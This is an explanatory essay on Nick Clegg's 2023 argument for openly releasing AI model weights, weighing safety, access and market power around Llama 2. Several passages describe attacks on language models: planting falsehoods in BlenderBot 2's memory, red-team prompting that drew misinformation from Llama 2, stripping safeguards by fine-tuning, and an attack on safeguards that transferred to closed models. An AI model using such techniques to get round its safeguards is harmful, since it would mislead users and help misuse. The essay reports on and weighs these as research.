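# Nick Clegg's 2023 Financial Times article defending openness in AI

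## What did Clegg argue, and what was he defending?

In July 2023 Nick Clegg argued in a Financial Times opinion article that technology companies should develop artificial intelligence more openly and often share their AI models. Clegg was then president of global affairs at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, and had been Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015. About a week after the article, Meta released its newest language model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, and Clegg defended that decision in interviews. He has since left Meta and, according to City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, sits on the board of the infrastructure company Nscale.

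### Open and closed models in mid-2023

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to answer questions and write. The model stores what it learns as a very long list of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release such models, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model or alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

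The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's computers and lets people use the model only through an online service. This allows the developer to monitor what people ask, change the model, and block customers who abuse it. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and gives up that control over every downloaded copy.

"Open source" is an older and stricter term for software under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Meta used the term for Llama 2, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, objected. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it wrote that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, and that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It is also unclear what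 counts as the "source" of a trained model, a difficulty that ordinary software does not raise. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers release the whole production workflow, including the training data. By June 2026 neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative recognised Llama 2 as open source, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

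The leading companies had been moving away from openness. OpenAI made the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1, freely available (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). By February 2023 it had changed its mind, stating that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" (quoted by Chatham House). The next month its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise". Confino (2023) reports his remark alongside Meta's decision to open-source its models, in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*. Google also kept its models closed.

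Meta had tried a middle course with the first Llama. In February 2023 it offered the model and its weights to researchers, whom it approved case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread online. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who thought this "the worst place of all" because the general public still had little access, while any malicious person who looked for the model could get it. Meta stood by its approach.

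On 6 June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, reproduces their letter. The senators accepted that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model and that centralised AI could entrench the incumbent firms. But they thought that, for the time being, developers of centralised models could respond better to abuse, and they asked whether Meta had any guidelines for deciding when a model should not be public. Concern extended beyond open models. In March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems.

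### The article came before the model

Clegg's article appeared before Llama 2, though it is easy to mistake it for a commentary on the model. Meta announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. A blog post on competition policy, *(Over)simplifying the "AI control" debate?* (2023), quotes the article on Tuesday 11 July, and Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama*, published on 19 July, dates it to the week before. The article therefore appeared on 10 or 11 July.

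Clegg's article prepared the ground for the release of Llama 2, as its wording shows. He wrote that openness gives businesses, start-ups and researchers tools they could never build, "backed by computing power they can’t otherwise access". *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (Meta, 2023), which announced Llama 2, promised much the same people tools "backed by computing power they might not otherwise access".

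Meta released models in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a version tuned for conversation. They were free for research and most commercial use, though the licence restricted use by very large companies, and users had to accept a policy that prohibited certain uses. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper Meta published with the models, explains the training methods at length but gives much less detail about the training data. It gives the quantity, 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but doesn't list the sources, stating only that they were publicly available and did not include data from Meta's products or services. Meta held back a fourth size, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently, that is, to test it by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

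### The argument step by step

Clegg's first argument was practical. In a passage that National Technology News' *Openness around AI is 'the way forward'* quotes, he called it "not sustainable" for just a few large corporations to keep foundational technology in their hands. This reads more naturally as a prediction that exclusive control will not last than as a complaint about unfairness, and his later remarks support that reading. The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023) reports that, in a BBC interview after the release, he denied that firms were "at a T-junction" where they could choose whether to open-source, since others were doing it all the time. City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can't be kept* reports that he said at a later event that a world in which a few rich Californian companies keep the technology is "not going to stick". If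 the prediction is right, a company achieves less by holding back, but it doesn't follow that the company should hurry the process along.

He then appealed to the record of open sourcing. Meta's announcement of Llama 2 cited React, a framework for making web and mobile applications, and PyTorch, a framework for building AI systems. Meta's engineers developed and shared both, and both became industry standards. Clegg's January 2024 post on Meta's site, *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand*, restates much of the argument and adds the examples of internet infrastructure, web browsers and the cybersecurity industry. In all these cases, programmers can read and correct the software line by line. They cannot do this with a file of weights, so the record supports releasing weights only by analogy. A closer precedent is the more than 1,000 models, libraries and data sets that Meta had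 released for researchers over the previous decade, a figure Clegg gave in June 2023 in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*.

Clegg's boldest claim was about safety. In a passage quoted by Social Media Today, he called it "a mistaken assumption" that releasing source code or model weights makes systems more vulnerable. He argued that outside developers and researchers can identify problems that would take "teams holed up inside company ..." much longer to find. His example was BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot that the company improved after researchers had tricked it.

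Clegg next argued that openness widens access, since few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch. The technical paper supports this point. Touvron and colleagues report that pretraining the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, a specialised processor, which is equivalent to running a single chip for nearly 380 years. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that computing without paying for it.

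Clegg's conclusion that openness is "the best antidote" to fears about AI depends heavily on timing. He wrote that the "most dystopian warnings" concerned one or more technological leaps still to come, and that the chatbots of 2023 were a world away from the "supersized frontier models" that might in theory reach superintelligence. (A frontier model is among the most capable of its time.) He said people were "still in the foothills debating the perils we might find at the mountaintop", and that there was time for both the technology and the guardrails to develop. A reader who accepts the rest of the article but thinks dangerous models are close has no reason to accept a general policy of release.

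Clegg wrote in the article that opening up was not altruistic and that Meta believed it to be in its own interest. He told NPR, the American public radio network, the same thing in an interview that member station WFAE (2023) carried on 19 July. He said free models would start "a kind of flywheel of innovation", and Meta could then build the results into its own products.

### Four meanings of openness

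The word "openness" covers several practices in the article, and they differ a good deal in what a company gives up.

One kind of openness Clegg defended was publishing explanations of how AI systems work. He pointed to 22 "system cards" that Meta had released on 29 June, which describe in plain language how AI ranks what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed* reported that the card for Instagram's feed lists, among its signals, how likely a user is to spend more than 15 seconds in the session. The cards don't cover language models, and nobody can use them to run or copy a ranking system. Even so, Clegg wrote in his June post that Meta had to be careful not to disclose signals that would help people get around its defences against harmful content. This is a security argument for secrecy, and his Financial Times article rejects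 a similar argument about code and weights.

Another kind of openness is working with other companies. Clegg cited the Partnership on AI, which Meta founded with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and the partnership's framework for handling AI-generated media. He also called for stress-testing, his term for red-teaming. A company can collaborate and stress-test its models without making them available to download. Google, for example, was a member of the partnership while it kept its language models closed.

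The remaining practice, releasing code or weights, was the one in dispute. Platformer's writer remarked that almost no one could disagree with Meta's general call for companies to be more open about how their systems work. But a company can release a model's weights without explaining much about the model, as the senators' letter shows. Hawley and Blumenthal complained that Meta had documented the first Llama sparsely, and that OpenAI had published more extensive documentation for its closed models. So the system cards and the partnership are evidence that Meta favoured transparency, but they do little to support the claim that publishing weights is safe.

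### The exceptions

Axios reported that Clegg had written that closed models are sometimes necessary for safety, and he told Axios that Meta does not open-source models automatically. Social Media Today took him to be proposing that companies open-source all their AI work, which is further than he went.

Meta had made such an exception a month before. On 16 June it described Voicebox, a model that generates speech and can match the style of a voice from a two-second recording. In *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), the company said it was withholding the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse". It instead published audio samples and a research paper, along with an account of a classifier that can tell Voicebox's output from real speech. Voicebox was nowhere near superintelligent, but Meta withheld it because of one particular harmful use. Its practice therefore already included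 a reason for closure unrelated to how advanced the technology is.

For much stronger models, Clegg wrote only that they "may necessitate a different response". He was more definite in the NPR interview, which GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, published in a fuller written version. If AI systems become extremely powerful, he said, "we should keep them under lock and key", though he did not know whether that would be "in 24 months or 24 years". He said governments, not the industry, should then decide whether it was safe to open-source them. Clegg named no test or level of ability for determining when systems had become that powerful.

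This gap soon became more awkward as Meta's stated ambition changed. In July Clegg told Axios that Meta was not aiming to create "all-singing, all-dancing artificial general intelligence". In his January 2024 post he approvingly described Zuckerberg's long-term vision of building general intelligence and open-sourcing it "responsibly".

### "Quite stupid"

In interviews during release week, Clegg made the point about timing much more bluntly than he had in the article. He told Axios that Llama 2 did not belong with frontier models and was "much, much dumber" than a general intelligence. On the BBC's Today programme on 19 July, he said that many warnings of existential threats concerned models that did not yet exist. In *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*, Taylor (2023) quotes him calling Meta's models "quite stupid" in many ways and "great gigantic auto-fill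 tools" that guess the next word. He also dismissed the computer scientist Wendy Hall's comparison with nuclear weapons as "complete hyperbole".

Meta's own measurements support Clegg on the narrower question of whether Llama 2 was a frontier model. Touvron and colleagues compared the largest version with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and the older GPT-3.5.

| Test (score in %) | Llama 2, 70 billion | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
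|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Llama 2 was far behind GPT-4 on all three. But on two of them it had nearly caught up with GPT-3.5, a closed commercial model, and Touvron and colleagues suggested that the conversational versions "may be a suitable substitute for closed-source models". Axios observed that Clegg wanted people to be impressed by Llama 2, but not so impressed that they worried about it in the wrong hands. Those aims are compatible if a model can be useful to a business without being much use to a criminal. That was a defensible view of Llama 2 in the summer of 2023, but calling the model stupid does not establish it, because fraud and disinformation do not require superintelligence. Clegg conceded to NPR that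 Meta could not rule out such uses.

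## Does publishing a model's weights make it safer?

Clegg argues that publishing a model's weights makes it safer because more people can look for flaws. A company can employ only so many testers, and they tend to share its assumptions about how people will use a model. If it publishes the weights, thousands of outsiders with other skills and purposes can try to break the model and report what they find, and the company can correct the next version. In his January 2024 post, Clegg added that a company's own staff learn from seeing how others use its tools, and that academics and journalists can test its claims "instead of having to take their word for it". Zuckerberg made the same argument on the day Meta released Llama 2, in a Facebook post quoted by Anthony Cuthbertson of The Independent. He wrote that if software is open, "more people can scrutinise it to identify and fix potential issues".

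Outside scrutiny makes a model safer only if outsiders find a flaw that the company missed and report it, the company can fix it, and people switch to the corrected version. Clegg's evidence mostly concerns the early steps, while his critics concentrate on the last one.

### The BlenderBot example

The article's one worked example is BlenderBot. In the passage that Social Media Today quotes, Clegg wrote that researchers found BlenderBot 2 "could be tricked into remembering misinformation" and that BlenderBot 3 was more resistant as a result. He didn't name the researchers, but his description closely fits *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023).

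BlenderBot 2 kept short written notes on what people told it about themselves and consulted them in later conversations. It seldom noted anything impersonal. When Atkins and colleagues gave it 7,178 statements about Covid-19, it stored about 5% of them. When they put a remark about a favourite ice cream before each statement, it stored 93%. They then paired ten personal remarks with fifteen well-known falsehoods, and the chatbot stored the falsehood in 114 of the 150 combinations. When it relied on memory alone, 59% of its later answers on these topics contained the planted falsehood, compared with 13% when nobody had planted it.

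Outsiders found a real flaw here, but they didn't need the weights to find it. The attack took only a brief conversation, so anyone could have tried it on a chatbot that Meta kept on its own computers. Having a copy did allow a much better study, because the researchers could script 12,890 conversations and read the notes the program made and retrieved. BlenderBot 3 was too large for them to run, so they chatted with Meta's public demo and could offer only a few examples, rather than rates like those they had measured before. A closed developer could give researchers similar access without publishing anything, but only if it chose to.

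Clegg's "as a result" is harder to support. Meta launched BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, before Atkins and colleagues posted their paper in April 2023, though they may have told Meta about the flaw earlier, or Clegg may have had other research in mind. The researchers found that the falsehoods they had used on BlenderBot 2 failed on BlenderBot 3, most likely because of a filter for sensitive topics. The filter seemed to work as a list of known falsehoods, because BlenderBot 3 still remembered and repeated new ones that the researchers made up. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) also reported that the new model, before Meta added its protections, was about as safe as BlenderBot 2.

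The largest BlenderBot 3 wasn't fully open either. Anyone could download the two smaller versions, but people had to apply for the one with 175 billion parameters, according to *BlenderBot 3*, a page from ParlAI, Meta's platform for chatbot research. Meta gathered its feedback through the demo, which within days had 70,000 conversations and some bad publicity. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, called the chatbot "occasionally anti-Semitic". Users who gave feedback had flagged 0.11% of its messages as inappropriate.

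Meta used this feedback to train an updated model, BlenderBot 3x. The training data came from more than 353,000 of the demo's conversations, as Xu, Ju and colleagues describe in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. About 30% of the participants had been hostile or had tried to trick the chatbot, which made their conversations useful for safety training. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new model's responses as good, compared with 85.3% of the old model's. The new model also gave safer responses in difficult conversations.

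This is a better-documented case of outsiders improving a model than the one Clegg chose, but it depended on a service that Meta ran and could monitor. People who run their own copies don't automatically send their conversations back to the developer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers of open models generally lack the feedback and usage records that closed developers use to improve their models. So publishing weights brings in more researchers but can leave the developer knowing less about how people ordinarily use the model.

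### Testing with and without the weights

According to the Irish Times, Clegg also said that 350 people had stress-tested Meta's models over several months, and that Llama 2 was safer than any other large language model available on the internet. Meta organised the testing itself before the release, so it is evidence that the company took care, but it doesn't show what public scrutiny adds to safety.

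The public test came in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, where by Clegg's account more than 2,500 hackers could stress-test the model. They tested it by typing prompts, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic submitted closed models to the same event. Time reported on a smaller test in October, also done with prompts, in which about 40 experts in climate science and disease met at the Royal Society in London and got Llama 2 to produce misinformation, including a claim that ducks could absorb air pollution. Meta sent an observer and said it would use the findings to strengthen its safeguards. The findings support Clegg on the value of outside testers, because the failures had remained after months of testing by Meta, but the experts didn't need the weights to find them.

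Other research does need the weights. Kapoor and colleagues list work on how models function internally and some research on security and safety. They add that closed developers regularly retire old models, which prevents other scientists from repeating an experiment. Even researchers who favour restricting the most capable models accept much of this. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that some behaviour appears only after somebody modifies a model, so evaluators must be able to experiment with fine-tuning. Companies that offer fine-tuning through an online service often limit what customers can do.

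A recent example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, from Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers. They had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

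Research like this consists of retraining models repeatedly, which most people outside the large companies can do only with open models. It is good evidence that open models are useful for safety research. But small models were enough for much of the work, so it is weak evidence about whether a company should publish its most capable model. The agents also worked on failures that public tests already measure, whereas Clegg argues partly that outsiders will discover problems nobody has thought to test for.

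Publishing a model's weights does not disclose its training data. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports of new Meta large language model, Llama 2*, Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds welcomed the release because it allowed scrutiny, but found Meta's silence about the training data frustrating. Without the data, researchers cannot trace a bias to its origin or easily tell whether a model did well on a test because it was trained on the questions.

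### A released copy stays released

If outsiders find and report a serious flaw, the developer of an open model can stop distributing the model but cannot take back the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. Seger and colleagues write that there is no "undo" function.

The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. People who want the model for something harmful have good reason to keep the old one, and honest users may keep it too. An ordinary software update usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability that some users will want to keep.

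The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. Companies that specialise in hosting open models can monitor for abuse to some extent, but nobody monitors a model on a private computer. Finally, anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and *Beyond the Binary* adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident.

Much of the responsibility for safety therefore passes to the developers who build on the model. Meta published a guide for them with Llama 2. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) argued that the company was placing "a huge amount of trust" in these developers, and that even those with the best intentions might struggle because the guide gave few specifics.

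These differences make the success of open-source software a weak precedent. Seger and colleagues draw on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked when publishing a technology helps defenders more than attackers. With software, attackers would probably find many of the flaws anyway, and programmers can usually write a complete fix and send it out automatically. With a language model, developers often don't understand the cause of a failure, their fixes are partial, and many copies never receive them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication will tend to favour attackers as models become more capable. Research on open models can also help both sides. Researchers used Llama 2 and another open model to develop an attack on safeguards that also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their work revealed a weakness the companies had missed, both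 to the companies and to attackers.

Meta's critics made parts of this argument at the time. Hawley and Blumenthal preferred centralised models for this reason, and also wrote in their letter about the first Llama that Meta appeared to have "put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors". In July, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, quoted the letter in its *AI Safety Newsletter #15* and applied the criticism to Llama 2. The center expected the model to be valuable to safety researchers but thought malicious use equally likely, and noted that criminals were already using generative AI for phishing emails. It concluded that Meta had either ignored misuse or bet that some misuse now would bring more safety later.

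The second of these describes Clegg's position fairly, if unkindly. But the newsletter left out a third possibility, closer to what Clegg said in interviews, that Llama 2 would add very little to what criminals could already do. The phishing example doesn't settle this, since the criminals had managed without Llama 2.

Seger and colleagues also suggest ways to get outside scrutiny without releasing a model publicly. A developer can release it in stages, let vetted researchers download it, give them a more flexible online service, or pay people who report problems. They admit these schemes have weaknesses. For instance, a company that picks its own auditors can pick friendly ones, whereas anybody can examine a published model without asking. Clegg's point about accountability is strongest here, because scrutiny of a published model doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

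### Hall's comparison and Clegg's reply

Wendy Hall, who co-chaired a review of AI for the British government, attacked the release in much stronger terms. The Irish Times reported her saying that nobody could regulate Meta's model and that releasing it was like "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". The comparison greatly overstated what Llama 2 could do, but it had more merit as a point about control. Oli Buckley, a cyber security researcher at the University of East Anglia, told the Science Media Centre that the authorities can at least identify people who buy the parts for a nuclear weapon, while it is much harder to identify who is exploiting AI. He also said that nobody yet knew whether Llama 2 would be a problem.

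Lawrence Lessig, the founder of Creative Commons and an advocate of open software, later used a similar image. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compared open weights to a free bomb that perhaps nobody can defuse. He worried mainly about future models and thought the ones available then were unlikely to pose a significant risk.

Clegg's more substantial answer to Hall was that others were open-sourcing models anyway. If a criminal can download a similar model from somebody else, Meta prevents little by withholding its own. The strength of this reply depends on how similar the other models are. The Center for AI Safety described Llama 2 as the most capable open model available, so by that description people were getting something they could not previously download. And if every company reasons as Clegg did, each can say that its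 model is only slightly better than the last one released, and the danger can grow a good deal without any single release appearing to matter.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea behind Clegg's reply into a test that can also count against a release. What matters, they argue, is marginal risk, the danger that open models add beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search. (One of their 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta.) For each kind of misuse, an analyst should go through six steps:

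1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The answer depends on the kind of misuse. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for cyberattackers' automated searches for software flaws, because tools for this already existed and defenders could use AI too. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, had already caused clear harm, and were hard to defend against. That finding concerns image generators, not Llama 2,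 but it contradicts any general claim that publishing weights is harmless.

The most serious fear about language models was that they would help somebody cause a pandemic. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues tested Llama 2 for this by having participants pose as malicious users and seek information about acquiring a pandemic agent. The ordinary version of the model mostly refused, while a version with its safeguards removed gave some participants much of what they were looking for.

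The experiment by Gopal and colleagues showed that the safeguards on a published model were unreliable. It did not show how much the model added, because no comparison group used only a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues found that the study omitted four of their six steps for assessing risk, including existing risk and evidence of marginal risk, and pointed out that such information was already public. Gopal and colleagues, however, were mainly concerned about what the same loss of safeguards would mean for more capable models in future.

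In a 2024 trial by the research organisation RAND, small teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Kapoor and colleagues cite the trial, with another study from the same year, as evidence that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

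RAND's result favours Clegg's view of the models of 2023, though not conclusively. The trial had so few teams that it could have missed a modest effect. It also measured how much language models helped in general, without isolating the effect of letting people download a model and remove its safeguards. Because the result covers only models from 2023, assessing the misuse of later ones requires separate evidence.

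Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their test as a complete rule for deciding what to release. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has foreseen. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they examined. So in early 2024 critics had not shown that a model like Llama 2 added much danger, and nobody had shown that open models in general added none.

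### Better models later, or a safe release now

Clegg called it a mistake to think that releasing weights makes systems more vulnerable, and supported this by describing how a later system had improved. Whatever Meta learned from BlenderBot 2 could help the people who used BlenderBot 3, but it didn't change the copies of BlenderBot 2 that people had already downloaded. Scrutiny can make each model better than the last, but the safety of a particular release depends on what the worst-intentioned person who obtains the model can do with it, for as long as copies exist.

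Meta itself held back Voicebox and one size of Llama 2. It would have had no reason to wait if scrutiny after release were enough to make a model safe.

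## Does it spread the benefits and weaken the largest companies' hold?

Clegg also promised that if Meta gave its models away, businesses and researchers could build things they could never have afforded to build from scratch, and a few rich companies would no longer control the technology. There is strong evidence that open models widen the use of AI, but the evidence about power is more mixed, because a company can let everyone use its model and still be one of the few able to make the next one.

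### What a free model saves

Newcomers find it hard to pay for training a model, since they have to do so before knowing whether anybody wants the product. With free weights, they pay only to adapt and run the model. Chatham House saw this as a business opportunity for small companies, because fine-tuning a model often costs far less than creating one.

In his January 2024 post, Clegg gave the example of Meditron, a medical language model that researchers at Yale and at EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, built on Llama 2. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes how they took the 70-billion-parameter version and continued its training on medical papers and clinical guidelines. This took 332 hours on 128 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to *Development and bilingual evaluation of Japanese medical large language model* (2024). That is about 42,500 chip-hours,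 a little over 1% of the 3.3 million Meta used for the whole Llama 2 family. Even if the largest model accounted for only half of Meta's total, the researchers used less than 3% as much computing as Meta did to train that model.

Few hospitals have 128 such chips. The Japanese team that reported Meditron's training time adapted a model a tenth of Meditron's size, for an estimated $595, so that clinics could avoid depending on an outside company's service. The team found its results promising but not yet good enough.

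Clegg called Meditron the best-performing open model in medicine. In the Japanese team's tests, it averaged 39.3, well behind Med42, another medical model built on Llama 2, which averaged 52.6. This counts against his claim about Meditron but helps his general argument, since separate groups had adapted the same free model and users could choose between their versions.

Meditron's later history fits Clegg's argument less well. The same EPFL laboratory has since published a successor, which Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fully Open Meditron*. They point out that the original inherited Llama 2's licence, and that Meta had disclosed neither the data nor the code it used to train the underlying model. They write that weights alone do not show whether a medical model learned from clinical guidelines or from the questions used to test it. They therefore started again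 from models, including the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers publish everything. Their medical training raised the larger Apertus model's average score on medical tests from 47.2% to 53.8%. But they generated many of their training examples with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so even this project relied on a large company's release.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the best figures on the wider effect. It tracks about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026 people had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times, six times the total of a year earlier. Meta's Llama family accounted for 476 million of those downloads. In August 2024, 44% of the new adapted models published on the site were based on one of Meta's.

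Download counts are a rough measure because they include automated requests and count a company only once if it downloads a model once, even if it serves millions of customers. An adapted model is better evidence that somebody did some work, but it doesn't show that anybody uses the result. In a survey reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, also found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The obstacle developers named most often was the cost of computing, which free weights don't remove.

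### The case against "clammy hands"

At a 2024 event in Meta's London offices, Clegg said AI should not stay in the "clammy hands" of a few very large and wealthy Californian companies, City AM reported. He asked whether anyone could imagine only the firms with enough chips, money and data shaping the technology people will use to communicate for generations. Meta is itself such a company, but that doesn't make his question a bad one.

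Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who did not share Meta's stake in the issue, made a related point. He told the Science Media Centre that until Llama 2's release, the public had mostly heard that only large technology companies could control AI. If that was true, he found it "very disturbing", because society would be handing the regulation of its information to a few bodies with no democratic accountability. He welcomed the release for making people aware that other futures were possible, but did not say that Llama 2 solved the problem.

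Open weights give customers some protection against a dominant supplier. A business that rents a closed model has to accept the supplier's price rises and rule changes or switch to another model, while one with its own copy can carry on as before. A free alternative also limits what the supplier can charge those who still rent. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fortune that a capable free model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price.

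### The licence and the missing data

Meta did not give Llama 2 to everybody on equal terms. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, reported that any company with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a licence. Snapchat had about 750 million, and analysts expected TikTok to pass 800 million that year. Another clause barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other large language models.

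The clause about 700 million users attracted more attention, but it did less harm to Clegg's argument. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma wrote in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that a similar term in a later Llama licence gave Meta a "chokehold" on viable competitors. That seems too strong. Meta based the threshold on a company's size on the release date, so a start-up that passed it later would not have needed permission for the version it already had. The clause kept out a few giants, the companies Clegg said he wanted to weaken, while exempting Meta. The ban on improving rival models was much broader, because it applied to start-ups and universities of any size that wanted to develop their own models.

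Nobel and colleagues are more persuasive about the training data, which Meta kept secret. They argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build something like Llama 3. Anyone who wants to redesign the model and train it afresh needs the data. Apple, by contrast, could build its own operating system on other people's open-source software because it had the source code. An outsider with Llama 2 could make Meditron, but then had to wait for Meta to produce a better base model.

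Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, objected to the word "democratising". She told the Science Media Centre that Meta had developed the model "behind closed doors", and that democratic AI would require public discussion, before release, of decisions such as whose data to use. She also worried that marginalised people would bear the harms while developers found new ways to profit. Her standard is much more demanding than Clegg's. He was mainly offering access, and a company can widen access to a product without giving the public any say in its development.

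### Who owns the computers

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker took the objection about power further in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accepted that openness lets people examine, reuse and extend AI systems. But they argued that a few large companies still own the computing power needed to build and run these systems at scale, and that open models can entrench those companies by bringing them more customers.

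The distribution of Llama 2 fits this account. Clegg's 2024 post lists Microsoft, Google and Amazon among the partners offering the model. A start-up that stopped paying OpenAI and switched to Llama 2 could easily end up renting computers from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, puts the combined market share of the three biggest cloud companies at 63%. By its overall measure, however, that market is only moderately concentrated, so customers have some choice of provider.

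Meta had no cloud business. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that it needed partners to host Llama, whereas Google, Microsoft and Amazon could supply computing along with their AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said Meta stood to gain free work from outside developers, fees from cloud companies, and a position like Google's Android in mobile phones, as the base others build on. Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London called Llama's release "a strategic brain grab" in comments to the Science Media Centre.

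Clegg never hid Meta's commercial motive, and in January 2024 he repeated that openness was "in our own interests too". That self-interest doesn't refute his argument, because a start-up saves the same amount whatever Meta hopes to gain, and a profitable policy is more likely to continue than one that relies on generosity.

The motive does affect how far anyone should rely on the policy, since a company's interests change. Siegel (2026) complained in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* that companies releasing open models don't promise to release their most capable systems openly in future. He called openness that they can switch off "a favor". Meta later changed its release policy, and developers who had built on Llama kept the copies they had but had no claim on Meta's next models.

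### Open models in 2026

By late 2026 open models were much closer to the best closed ones than Llama 2 had been. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models of the Llama 2 era on a scale where the best result was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 scored 39.9, a gap that open models did not close until July 2024. Meta's own tests had put the two models closer together. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the distance in days, by finding when a closed model first reached the score of today's best open one.

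| Open-weight leader, 3 December 2026 | Score | Behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | 177 days |

The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka counts only models the public can use, so companies may have reached these scores privately earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap may be wider than this. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions were private.

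For most commercial purposes, a delay of a few months matters less than price. Mozilla reported that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Clegg had hoped for this sort of competition, though Meta no longer supplied much of it.

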